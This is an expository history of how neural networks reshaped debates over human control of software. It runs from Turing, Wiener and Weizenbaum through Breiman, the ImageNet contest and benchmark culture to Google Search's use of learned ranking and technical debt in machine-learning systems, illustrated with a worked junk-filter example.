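# How learned software changed the debate over human control of computing

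## What controlling a program meant before programs were learned

Software is the set of instructions and data that makes a general-purpose computer do a particular job. For most of the history of computing, people wrote those instructions. Since about 2012, neural networks have taken over a growing share of the work, first in recognising images and speech, later in producing text and code. A neural network's behaviour comes from a large collection of numbers, which an automatic procedure called training adjusts until the network does well on examples. Nobody writes these numbers or can tell from looking at them what a large network will do. Programmers sometimes call hand-written software "Software 1.0" and learned software "Software 2.0", after a 2017 essay by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

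Before learned software disrupted the debate over control, programmers had disagreed for decades about how to make sure that a program does what people want. Nearly all of them assumed that a program was a text that one person had written and another could check. But they had less control over such programs than the usual contrast between written and learned software suggests, so they also lost less of it when neural networks arrived.

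### A filter that somebody wrote

A programmer writes source code, a list of instructions in a language such as C or Python. The code follows a strict grammar, but a trained person can read it. A processor cannot run C directly, so another program, the compiler, translates the source code into machine code, the numerical instructions that the processor carries out. Because the translation is mechanical, programmers reason about the source code and seldom look at the machine code.

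For example, a single line of source code can make a filter flag a message as junk if it contains the word "prize" and its sender isn't in the user's address book.

People can control such a line of code through reading, specification, proof and editing. A colleague who has never met the author can read the line and work out what will happen to any message, including one that nobody has sent yet. A specification states what a program should do, separately from how the program does it. Here it might require that the filter never flag a known sender. Testers can check the program against the specification one chosen case at a time. For example, a tester can send a message about a prize from a known address and check that it arrives, but this settles only that case.

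Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification on every possible input, including inputs nobody has tested. The proof for this filter is short. The rule flags a message only when both conditions hold, and the second condition fails for every known sender, so the filter never flags a message from a known sender.

Lastly, people can edit the line. Suppose criminals hijack the accounts of users' friends and send prize messages with links. The programmer changes the second condition to "the sender is unknown or the message contains a link", and knows before running anything that the edit will change the result only for messages from known senders that contain both "prize" and a link. The edit also violates the specification. The old proof fails at the changed condition, and somebody has to decide whether to change the rule or the specification.

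### The same filter, learned

A learned filter can start from the same facts about a message. One such filter adds 1.2 if the message contains "prize", 0.9 if the sender is unknown and 0.7 if there is a link. It then subtracts 1.5 and flags the message if the total is above zero. Training sets the three added numbers, called weights, and the 1.5, called an offset.

| What the message has | Score | Learned filter | Original rule |
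|---|---|---|---|
| "prize", unknown sender | 0.6 | flags | flags |
| "prize", link | 0.4 | flags | passes |
| unknown sender, link | 0.1 | flags | passes |
| all three | 1.3 | flags | flags |

No single sign is enough to flag a message, since even "prize" alone scores −0.3. The filter therefore flags any message with at least two of the three signs. Nobody chose that rule, but a reader can work it out by hand from the weights.

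Training finds the weights by search. People first mark a collection of messages as wanted or unwanted. A formula called the loss measures how far the filter's outputs are from those marks. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the loss, moves every weight a little in the better direction, and repeats.

Suppose a friend sends a link to a school prize-giving. The original rule lets the message through, but the learned filter gives it a score of 0.4 and flags it. Cutting the weight for "prize" to 0.7 lets the message through without changing how the filter classifies any other message. The more obvious repair, cutting the weight for links from 0.7 to 0.2, lowers the message's score to −0.1, but it also lets through a link from a stranger, whose score drops from 0.1 to −0.4. The better edit is easy to find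 only because the three signs have eight combinations, few enough to check them all, whereas twenty signs would have more than a million.

In practice, engineers usually correct a learned filter by adding examples and training it again. A common loss function converts the score *s* into a probability that the message is junk, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). For a wanted message, the loss is −ln(1 − *p*). For the friend's message, *p* is 0.60 and the loss is 0.91. With a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent lowers the weights for "prize" and for links by 0.06 each and raises the amount subtracted by 0.06. The loss falls to 0.81 and the score to 0.22, so the filter still flags the message and needs two more steps to pass it. The same first step lowers the score of a link from a stranger to −0.02, so it now passes. Training on many messages at once guards against such side effects, to the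 extent that the examples cover the cases that matter.

A neural network consists of many such sums in layers. Each unit, or neuron, adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple function (often one that replaces negative results with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. The inputs to the first layer may be things a person can name, but later layers receive the results of earlier sums, which have no labels. A person can read three weights, but the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 had about 60 million. Reading them at one a second would take nearly two years, and the reader would still not know what the network does with a given photograph. The source code for such a network is quite readable, but it specifies only the arithmetic and the training procedure, and the network's behaviour depends on the weights.

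Learned programs are also harder to specify. People tend to use training for tasks they cannot put into words, such as recognizing a cat in an image, so labeled examples have to stand in for a specification. That leaves little against which to prove the program correct.

### Turing's pupil and Wiener's checkers player

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), one of the first people to think seriously about learning machines, wanted to teach a computer to pass for a person in typed conversation because programming it by hand would take too long. He guessed that the job might need a billion binary digits of storage, and he produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need fifty years, and Turing wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable". He proposed to write a much simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and educate it, partly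 through rewards and punishments.

The drawback was that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict what the pupil would do. Turing contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. He added that programmers achieve this only with a struggle.

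Ten years later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described working examples, the programs IBM had developed to play checkers (draughts). Such a program scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces won and freedom of movement, just as the learned filter scores a message. From time to time it stopped playing, went over the record of past games and looked for the weighting that best separated wins from losses. After ten to twenty hours, the program could beat the person who had written it. Its list of factors was still fixed, but Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

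Wiener worried mostly about speed. He allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but their understanding could come too late, because a machine may finish its task long before anyone knows how it did so. An off switch does not solve this, since the operator also has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because they send back no signals about their position. In his industrial example, a program runs a bottle factory for maximum output, and the owner goes bankrupt on bottles he cannot sell before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. If people cannot interfere once a machine has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

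Wiener's argument comes close to what AI safety researchers would say half a century later. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a reader was struck by the overlap with the forum's own debates about AI risk. The overlap is weak evidence that anyone took the idea from Wiener. His bottle factory example also doesn't depend on learning, because a hand-written program with the wrong target would ruin the owner just as fast.

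### Programs that were written and still not understood

Turing also had a small hand-written program on the Manchester computer that was a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they do not understand. Given any sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these results to predict the output for a new number. The program baffled outsiders only because they lacked the source code, but having the code turned out not to be enough to understand large programs.

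Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became the best-known critic on this point. In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks back on them, and he was shocked by how seriously some psychiatrists took it. In *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, a chapter of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum granted that the programmer has an authority no playwright or emperor ever had, as the sole lawgiver of a world that obeys. But the programmer he portrays there builds systems so tangled that nobody else understands them, and he may not understand them himself. In an earlier version of the portrait, Weizenbaum (1975) wrote that each time such a programmer tries to improve his system, some other part of it collapses, because the parts work together almost by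 accident. The 1976 book also has a chapter called "Incomprehensible Programs". The magazine Computers and People (1976) reprinted the book's introduction and highlighted his remark that the old truism about computers doing only what they are told is "problematical", since there are many ways to tell a computer something.

Ronni Rosenberg, one of Weizenbaum's students, developed the complaint into a thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), and credited him with inspiring it. She argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is asking and for what purpose. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but opaque to the analysts who have to modify it. She warned that people who can neither check a system nor do without it drift from relying on it to trusting it. She quoted a 1972 article in which Weizenbaum had described the result: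 "No human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says.'"

Some computer scientists hoped that formal proof would provide the assurance they could no longer get from reading a program. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) disputed this in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because other mathematicians have read its proof, retold it, used it and found no flaw, rather than because of its chain of formal steps. They thought nobody would do the same for the verification of a program, and imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back 20,000 lines of proof that no colleague will want to hear about.

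De Millo and colleagues' second argument, about specifications, has lasted better. What people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to translate one into the other, and no proof covers that translation. The users of the message filter want to be rid of junk, and "never flag a known sender" is somebody's guess at what that means. Real specifications are also enormous. De Millo and colleagues cite the payroll of the French national railway, which has more than 3,000 pay rates. Specifications also change whenever the program fails in use, and after a few rounds of adjusting each to fit the other, agreement between the two proves little.

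They also thought little of editing as a means of control. Changing one line, or sometimes one bit, can break a large program in ways nobody foresees, while substantial changes may have no noticeable effect. (Gradient descent, by contrast, requires a small change in a weight to make only a small change in the loss.) They also had examples of hand-written code that worked for reasons nobody knew. Engineers used an algorithm called Reverse Cuthill-McKee for years because it beat its predecessor in tests and in production, before anyone proved why it did.

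The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a letter to the editor of the same journal. Looking back, he called some of the paper's observations excellent and its conclusions about verification wrong. He thought it contrasted sensible engineers who ignore proof with a caricatured view that only the most naive believers in proof held, though he admitted there were quite a few of those. Later work counts against the paper's strongest claim, that verifying any system flexible enough for real work is basically impossible. In the 2000s, Xavier Leroy and colleagues built CompCert, a working C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translations are faithful. There is still a gap between what people want and what they write down, for compilers as well as filters.

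### Breiman's two cultures

Statisticians had a similar quarrel that bears more directly on neural networks. In *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) divided the profession into two cultures. Members of the first assume that a fairly simple random process produced their data, estimate its few parameters and draw conclusions from them. Members of the second treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on data not used to fit it. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and himself in the second.

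Breiman attributed this to his thirteen years as a consultant. One client, the US Environmental Protection Agency, wanted to know whether chemical compounds contained chlorine. To find out, a trained chemist had to painstakingly examine each compound's mass spectrum, a record of the fragments into which the molecule breaks. Breiman had data on 30,000 known compounds. He used 25,000 to grow a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and the other 5,000 to test it. The tree was right 95% of the time. When he described the method to a prominent statistician, the statistician first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

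Breiman thought accuracy and simplicity were usually in conflict, and he illustrated this by grading his own tools. He gave a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest, which takes a vote among a hundred or so trees, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. On a letter-recognition task, the forest cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4%. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why.

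He also gave a reason to distrust models that people can read. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, from different random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error, each giving a different picture of what mattered. Different simple equations can also fit the same data about equally well, so reading the weights of one shows how that equation works but not necessarily how the world does.

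Breiman proposed to get the second kind of knowledge by testing the black box from outside. On records of 155 hepatitis patients, a forest had an error rate of 12.3%, against 17.4% for logistic regression, the readable method that doctors preferred. He then scrambled one variable at a time and measured how much worse the forest predicted. Two of the 19 variables mattered most, and either one alone gave nearly all the predictive power. The regression had identified two different variables as important. This argument is good for medicine but weaker for controlling software, because there people need to understand the program itself, including what it will do with a patient unlike any of the 155.

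David Cox, one of the statisticians the journal invited to reply, accepted that a black box may be the better choice where the future resembles the data, as in short-term flood forecasting. But people often want to predict what happens when conditions change, such as how many fewer cancers there would be if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Cox thought such predictions became more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Another respondent, Bradley Efron, observed that the post office is happy with anything that reads handwritten addresses correctly, whereas the doctor who first studied the hepatitis patients also wanted to understand the disease.

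Breiman reported that support vector machines, a newer kind of black box, predicted more accurately than neural networks and were beginning to replace them.

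## How accuracy came to outrank understanding, 2012 to 2015

Support vector machines and other newer methods kept neural networks out of fashion for another decade. Neural networks were slow to train, and good results took patience and luck. On September 30, 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won the largest image-recognition contest by about ten percentage points. By 2014 nearly every entrant used a neural network, and the method was spreading through universities and companies. Researchers switched because AlexNet made fewer mistakes, although nobody could explain in any detail how it recognized a photograph.

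### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million labeled photographs, which Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues presented in 2009. From 2010 to 2017, its organizers ran a yearly contest using part of it. Entrants received over a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, many of them breeds of dog, and had to build a program to sort new ones. The organizers allowed five guesses per photograph and counted an error if none was right. Researchers call a shared dataset and score used to rank competing systems a benchmark.

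*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) reports that nobody entered a neural network in the first two years, and that the best error rate was 25.8%. The leading programs relied on features that people had designed. The computer scientist David Lowe introduced the best-known one, SIFT, in 1999. It divides a small patch of a photograph into a four-by-four grid and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions in each cell. This gives 128 numbers that change little when the light or the viewing angle does. A second step condensed the numbers from thousands of patches into one long list for the whole photograph. A support vector machine then learned from the labeled examples how to weight that list for each class.

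So people wrote only the first steps, and learned software already did the last one. Lowe could explain why measuring edges makes sense. But the lists ran to hundreds of thousands of numbers, and no engineer could have told from them why their weighted sum favored one breed of spaniel over another.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto dropped the designed features. Their network, AlexNet, took pixels as input and learned the weights in all eight of its layers through training. Its error rate was 16.4%, more than a third below the previous best. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, call its design nearly identical to that of a network Yann LeCun built in 1989. AlexNet had 60 million weights, compared with about 10,000 in LeCun's network. The team could train a network that large because they used graphics cards,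 which were made for video games and do many simple calculations at once.

### Why this win and not an earlier one

The margin alone does not explain the effect. A Swiss team under Jürgen Schmidhuber had won four computer-vision contests with neural networks in the previous sixteen months, and those wins changed little. Dotan and Milli think the size of the dataset was an important reason for the difference. In 2010, the established contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 classes and 19,737 images, while ImageNet had 1,000 classes and 1,461,406 images. ImageNet was then only a "taster" held alongside PASCAL, and Deng remembered skeptics asking why anyone would try to recognize thousands of kinds of object before getting one right.

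Winning at such a broad task persuaded people that the method would work elsewhere. Sutskever recalled thinking that anyone who did really well on ImageNet could solve image recognition. In 2019, researchers at Google observed that the whole field still assumed something like this and that nobody had tested it systematically.

Krizhevsky and colleagues also wrote that their result should improve if people simply waited for faster graphics cards and bigger datasets. Before 2012, the computing power used to train leading neural networks had doubled about every two years. Afterwards, by OpenAI's count, it doubled about every three and a half months.

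Participants named the contest as the cause. Matthew Zeiler, a winner in 2013, said it "was definitely what triggered the big explosion of AI today". LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton wrote in 2015 that mainstream researchers had largely abandoned networks like AlexNet until the contest. But all four had a stake in neural networks, and there were other causes. Google had founded its deep-learning laboratory, Google Brain, in 2011, and Zeiler also remembered promising results in speech recognition shortly before the contest.

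### A funder who wanted a number

Koch and Peterson trace the habit of treating a lower error rate as reason enough to change methods to the US government's frustration with AI research in the 1980s. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, including the officials who had introduced scored contests. They also read archives and analyzed 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018.

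DARPA, the US military's research agency, had long given large grants to a few AI groups and asked for little in return. Its program managers often could not judge the work. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they relied on the "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at presentations. The groups disagreed about what intelligence was and had no way to settle the question. When the commercial systems of the 1980s disappointed their buyers, much of the funding ended.

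Learned software beat hand-written rules on a benchmark a quarter of a century before AlexNet. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA program manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition. Every team would transcribe the same unfamiliar recordings, the team with the most correct words would get the grant, and all of them would have to share their methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first one in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a program built on hand-written rules, and the company BBN Technologies entered a statistical model trained on data. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly. Five more teams entered the next year, and BBN's model won easily.

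The practice spread from speech to text and images. Eventually the main machine-learning conferences seldom accepted papers that didn't report a record score. Koch and Peterson argue that this narrowed the idea of progress to predictive accuracy, at the expense of other qualities scientists usually look for in a theory, such as simplicity and the power to explain.

Machine learning researchers took a long time to rank accuracy above understanding. In the 1980s and early 1990s, they favored methods people could follow, such as decision trees. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked authors for theoretical and psychological evaluations as well as scores. Papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed how much data a method needed. Under the leading mathematical theories of learning, a good method was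 also economical, either in data and computing time or in the complexity of its model. Researchers could give weight to these qualities because the main methods were about equally accurate with the data and computers of the time.

AlexNet broke the tie between neural networks and the other methods. Neural networks kept improving with more data and more graphics cards, while the other methods could not use either as well. Koch and Peterson searched their 90,000 papers for keywords from five approaches and estimated how fast papers on each were appearing. The rate rose sharply for neural networks in 2013 but stayed roughly level for the other four, whose share of the fast-growing field shrank as a result.

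Large companies reinforced the trend because they had the most data and computers. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding more of both was "the path of least resistance", because it guaranteed an improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough might never come. A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that neural networks created a feedback loop because they were too opaque to judge easily by older methods such as peer review. A reviewer can't follow an argument through 60 million weights but can check an error rate, so the more researchers used neural networks, the more they depended on benchmarks.

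The evidence is stronger for the start of this shift, in the 1980s, than for its end. Koch and Peterson have evidence from the officials who set up the contests about why they did so. The publication counts show when researchers switched to neural networks, but they would look the same if researchers had switched only because neural networks did more of what people wanted. The counts also track types of model, so they can't show whether anyone came to care less about understanding how a model works.

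### Standards that shift with the winner

Dotan and Milli, a philosopher and a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, think the success of neural networks also changed the standard people judged them by. Their argument is philosophical, with neural networks as the case study, and they collected no data.

It starts from the observation that researchers commit themselves to a type of model. They take its early successes as a sign that it will work on other problems, and when it fails, they adjust it or call for more data before considering a different type. They also build what the model needs, which for neural networks meant large datasets, specialized chips and free software such as Google's TensorFlow. These made the next neural network easier to build. In time, researchers compare all models under conditions that suit the favored type.

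Dotan and Milli illustrate this with an imaginary graph of two models, one that does better with few examples and another that overtakes it with many. Which model is better depends on how many examples it is reasonable to collect. Someone who objects to mass data collection on privacy grounds, or to the electricity used in training, has reason to prefer the first model. A contest with over a million photographs and no limit on computing power favors the second. Dotan and Milli borrow a parallel from the history of physics, where Newton's early theory of light dealt with refraction and Huygens's with interference. An experiment on refraction could favor Newton's theory only for people who already thought refraction was the more important problem.

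Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. People who put accuracy ahead of it will choose a neural network and try to explain it afterwards, while people who must be able to follow the model may choose a simpler one. Comparing error rates can't settle which choice is right, because the disagreement is about how much errors matter compared with understanding.

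The timing partly conflicts with this account. Deng and colleagues built ImageNet before neural networks were popular, and other methods won the first two contests, so supporters of neural networks did not design the test they won. Accuracy had also been the main standard since the late 1980s, if Koch and Peterson are right. AlexNet's success had less effect on the choice of accuracy as the standard than on the resources researchers would use to achieve it. The two accounts support each other on this point, because Koch and Peterson report that tables showing only accuracy have largely replaced learning curves in machine-learning papers. Dotan and Milli offer no comparable evidence that researchers gave interpretability less weight in 2015 than in 2011.

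### What influential papers praised

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, looked for such evidence in research papers. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read more than 3,500 sentences from the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, and noted every quality presented as desirable.

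Performance came up in 96% of the papers, generalization to new data or tasks in 89% and efficiency in 84%. None mentioned people's autonomy, although the team had looked for ethical principles and user rights from the start. The papers rarely mentioned whether the people affected by a model could understand it or influence what it did. The team later trained a text classifier for each quality with at least 20 example sentences. These two qualities had fewer, so each accounts for less than 0.6% of the sentences. Researchers' own understanding had enough examples, and authors evidently wanted to know why their methods worked. One paper, for instance, complained that the reasons for the success of a popular training technique were "still poorly understood".

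After allowing for chance, Birhane and colleagues found only moderate agreement between pairs of readers on which qualities a paper praised. That is enough to distinguish 96% from almost nothing, but the 96% combines papers from before and after AlexNet, so it can't show that AlexNet changed anything. The team also ran its classifiers on NeurIPS papers going back to 1987 and found that claims about performance gradually became more common. They warn against relying on this result, but a gradual rise would fit a habit that began in the 1980s better than a sudden change in 2012. Company money is another possible cause, since the share of papers with corporate authors or funding rose from 45% in 2008 and 2009 to 79% in 2018 and 2019.

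Praise for performance is also common outside AI. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) used word lists to classify 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Researchers in computer vision, operating systems and computer architecture all stressed performance, and those in computer vision also stressed generalization and novelty. The difference from AI is that a colleague who doubts a claim about an operating system can read its source code.

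### The case for benchmarks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of the complaints about benchmarks, including that they favor large companies. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Statisticians advise keeping test data locked away, because people who test against the same data repeatedly end up fitting their models to its quirks. Machine-learning researchers put their test data on the internet and competed on it for years, which by that reasoning should have made their results worthless.

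Researchers later found that the rankings held up on other datasets. Models rank in much the same order on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, a much smaller dataset of tiny images in ten classes. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures that matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch and got the same ranking. The accuracy figures differed, however, even between similar datasets.

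This makes it unlikely that AlexNet won because of some peculiarity of ImageNet, and it largely confirms the hope that the contest raised in 2012. It is less useful to someone who has to control a program. An engineer can use a ranking to choose which of two networks to install, but not to predict how often that network will be wrong on the engineer's own photographs, or on which ones.

Benchmarks also let researchers make progress where theory would have held them back. The contests of 1987 and 1988 settled a question that linguists and engineers had argued over for years. In 2012 a leading theory of learning still gave researchers reason to avoid needlessly complex models, but AlexNet had dozens of weights for every training photograph. The theorist Rishi Sonthali told Koch and Peterson how practitioners had moved beyond this advice: "just make it bigger. And somehow nothing bad happened."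 Waiting for an explanation before using such networks would have taken years, and LeCun later made a similar argument for building systems before theory could explain them.

Hardt doubts that the same confidence is justified for language models. Their developers train them on huge amounts of web text, so outsiders can't tell whether a model has already practiced on something like the test. Current benchmarks also often combine scores from many tasks, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can change how the top models rank. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) goes further and argues that the benchmarks AI developers highlight now serve marketing more than measurement.

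### Rejected or never measured

Breiman advised putting accuracy first and seeking understanding afterwards. The ImageNet contest left understanding out, so how easy an entry was to understand had no effect on its ranking. A photograph of a spaniel has a correct label, but nobody had agreed on what would count as a correct explanation of how a network recognized the spaniel, or how to score one. *Critical Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* found that evaluations in papers from leading conferences were still narrow long afterwards.

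Yet researchers might have neglected interpretability even with a way to measure it. They had a good measure of how much data a method needed, the learning curve, but mostly stopped publishing it once large datasets were easy to get. What gets measured also depends on who builds the tests. A researcher told AIhub that about twelve institutions created the datasets that account for at least half of all dataset use in machine learning.

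Some researchers still wanted to know how the networks worked. In 2014, Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University published a method for visualizing what the layers of a network like AlexNet respond to. They used the images to find faults in AlexNet's first two layers, redesigned those layers and got a lower error rate on ImageNet.

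## What engineers could still check once parts of a system were learned, 2013 to 2017

Companies that adopted neural networks usually put them inside a large hand-written system that collected data, passed it to the network and acted on the result. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google estimated in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that machine-learning code made up 5% or less of a mature system. Engineers could still read, edit and test the hand-written code, but it now depended on a network they could not read.

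### Reading: the case of Google Search

Google ranks web pages by combining several hundred signals, each a number that describes a page or how well it fits a query. One signal depends on where the query's words occur on the page, and another on the text of links to the page. For years, engineers combined the signals with a hand-tuned formula, although Google had plenty of examples from which a program could have learned one. According to a post by glinden (2008), *Machines versus humans at Google*, Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, told the investor Anand Rajaraman that Google's best learned model already matched the formula on the company's own quality measures and sometimes beat it. Norvig suggested that the formula stayed because its makers believed they could do better than a machine, which he called hubris, and because they feared that a learned model would fail catastrophically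 on searches unlike any in its training data.

Pandu Nayak, Google's head of search quality, gave another reason in October 2023, when he testified in the US government's antitrust case against the company. In his first decade there, from 2004 to 2014, the search team used little machine learning because they thought they had to understand in detail how their systems worked. Things regularly went wrong, and the engineers wanted to trace each failure to its cause. Nayak testified that Google changed course in 2015 (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*).

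Two exhibits from 2025 describe this understanding. Both are notes of calls between Google engineers, the company's lawyers and an expert, so neither is sworn testimony. In the Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Nayak enters a query and opens an internal window that lists the ten results with each one's score on every main signal. Engineers design the signals so that raising a given signal always moves a page in the same direction. If a bad page ranks first, they can see which signal put it there. For example, one early signal compared how often people clicked a link with how often they saw it. It favored whichever link was already first, since people tend to click the top link even when the second is just as good. An engineer then changed the calculation to account for position.

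The other exhibit, the Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), shows that "hand-crafted" signals still involved learning. For most signals, engineers ran a regression on data such as clicks and human ratings to find the numbers that fit best. The engineers themselves chose the shape of each curve and what went into it. Such a signal is more like the three-weight junk filter than like AlexNet. Kim said that Google built nearly all its signals this way so that its engineers would know what to fix if anything broke.

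RankBrain, which Google introduced in 2015, was the first neural network in its ranking system. It turned the text of queries and pages into lists of numbers and used them to calculate how relevant each page was. Two queries that differ only by a synonym get similar lists, so RankBrain could use what people had clicked after one query to rank results for the other. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?*, it scored 10 percent higher than Google's own engineers on search evaluations. Amit Singhal, then head of search, approved it but hesitated to use machine learning more widely, because its workings were hard to see and its behavior could be unpredictable. RankBrain was already running when Singhal left in early 2016. His successor was John Giannandrea, the head of machine learning, as MarTech's *What's Next, As Google's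 Head Of Search Leaves* reported.

Google limited what RankBrain could do. Earlier steps cut the web down to a short list, and RankBrain adjusted the scores of only the top 20 or 30 pages. Engineers could weigh its output, like that of later networks such as DeepRank, against the other signals in the overall ranking formula. "We don't turn over the ranking as a whole to these large models," Nayak told the court. According to a 2019 Google presentation, the reason was that deep learning was still a black box. Nayak was confident that DeepRank had learned something about language and the world, but he could not say precisely what. Cost was another reason for the limits, since Nayak agreed that running RankBrain on hundreds of pages would have been too expensive.

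Google also had an interest in giving this account. The government argued that the company's lead came from its huge store of user data, and Google replied that it had invested more in people and technology. Kim spoke while Google was resisting demands to share data with competitors, and he called its repairable signals a big advantage over Microsoft's Bing, where engineers relied on complex learned functions. But the preference predates the government's 2020 lawsuit. In March 2017, Google's Gary Illyes told a conference that machine learning would not take over most of the ranking because it was too hard to debug, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2017). That November, the ranking engineer Paul Haahr wrote that problems of explaining AI came up at work every day, according to the same trade blog's *Google Engineer Cites Complexities Around AI Algorithms Explaining Themselves*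 (2017).

Nikhil Dandekar, who worked on Bing's ranking from 2007 to 2013, had a different experience. He wrote in *Do Search Engine Algorithms Get More Complicated Over Time?* that small improvements make a ranking system more and more complicated until somebody simplifies it by replacing tangled hand-written rules with machine learning. Kim and Dandekar may both be right, since a learned ranker can be simpler to maintain as a whole even if any single bad result is harder to explain. The Google engineer Pete Warden later argued that nobody could understand large systems anyway.

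Google has since relaxed its position. Its engineers found they could break DeepRank's output into parts resembling the traditional signals, and that combining these parts with the traditional signals gave better results. By January 2025, Nayak said, they were rethinking the whole search system with a larger role for language models.

### Editing: "changing anything changes everything"

Kim wanted engineers to know what to fix, but another group at Google had already written about systems in which they often didn't. *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, a workshop paper by Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014), and their longer 2015 paper both start from a metaphor that the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. Technical debt is the extra work that building something quickly creates later. Programmers limit it by dividing a program into parts that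 interact only in declared ways, so that a change to one part doesn't affect the others. Sculley and colleagues argued that learned models erode these boundaries because their behavior depends on data from all over the system.

They called the first problem entanglement, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The junk filter had weights of 1.2 for "prize", 0.9 for an unknown sender and 0.7 for a link, with an offset of 1.5. Suppose an engineer adds a fourth sign, that the message comes from a newly registered web domain. If the training messages from new domains are exactly those from unknown senders, the data give no basis for separating the two signs, and training may give each a weight of 0.45. The filter's results on those data stay the same. But a message with a link from an unknown sender at an old domain, which used to score 0.1, now scores 0.45 + 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.35 and gets through,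 although the engineer did not edit the rule for unknown senders. In hand-written code, adding a condition about domains would have left the other conditions unchanged.

Correction cascades arise when a team needs a slightly different model and builds it on top of an existing one. Suppose a foundation awards prizes, so the word "prize" is less suspicious in its mail. Its engineers take the score from the general filter and subtract 0.5 if the message contains that word. A message from a stranger that mentions a prize scores 0.6 in the general filter and 0.1 in the foundation's, and both flag it. Later, the general team improves its filter by cutting the weight for "prize" from 1.2 to 0.7. The same message now scores 0.1 in the general filter, which still flags it, but −0.4 in the foundation's, which lets it through. Sculley and colleagues warned that stacking several corrections can lead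 to a deadlock in which improving any one model makes the whole system worse.

An undeclared consumer is a program that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. For example, a calendar team might find the junk filter's scores in a log file and hide any invitation that scores above 0.5. If the filter's owners then retrain it and its weights and offset all double, it will still make the same decisions, because doubling a score does not change whether it is above zero. It will also pass all its owners' tests. But an invitation that used to score 0.4 will now score 0.8, and the calendar will hide it.

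Hand-written programs can have hidden connections too, but programmers have tools, such as compilers, that can trace which parts of a program depend on which others. Few such tools existed for data. Sculley and colleagues imagined a company that changes its product numbers and gives its model both the old and the new ones for a while. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, but the model still relies on them for some products. The researchers recommended regularly running the model with one input left out at a time to find inputs it didn't need, restricting access to its outputs, and keeping frozen copies of data that other teams might change. Each precaution takes extra work, and a frozen copy also goes out of date.

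The papers report what engineers at one company had seen and contain no measurements of how often these problems occur or what they cost. Sculley and colleagues admitted that technical debt has no strict measure. In their most expensive example, which involved ordinary code, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code was still in its system. Readers nevertheless took up the idea quickly. KDnuggets' *The High Cost of Maintaining Machine Learning Systems* (January 2015) described entanglement as a problem that better design might reduce, and some of the dependence on outside data as possibly intrinsic to machine learning. *Technical Debt*, a chapter of a later textbook, calls the first paper very influential.

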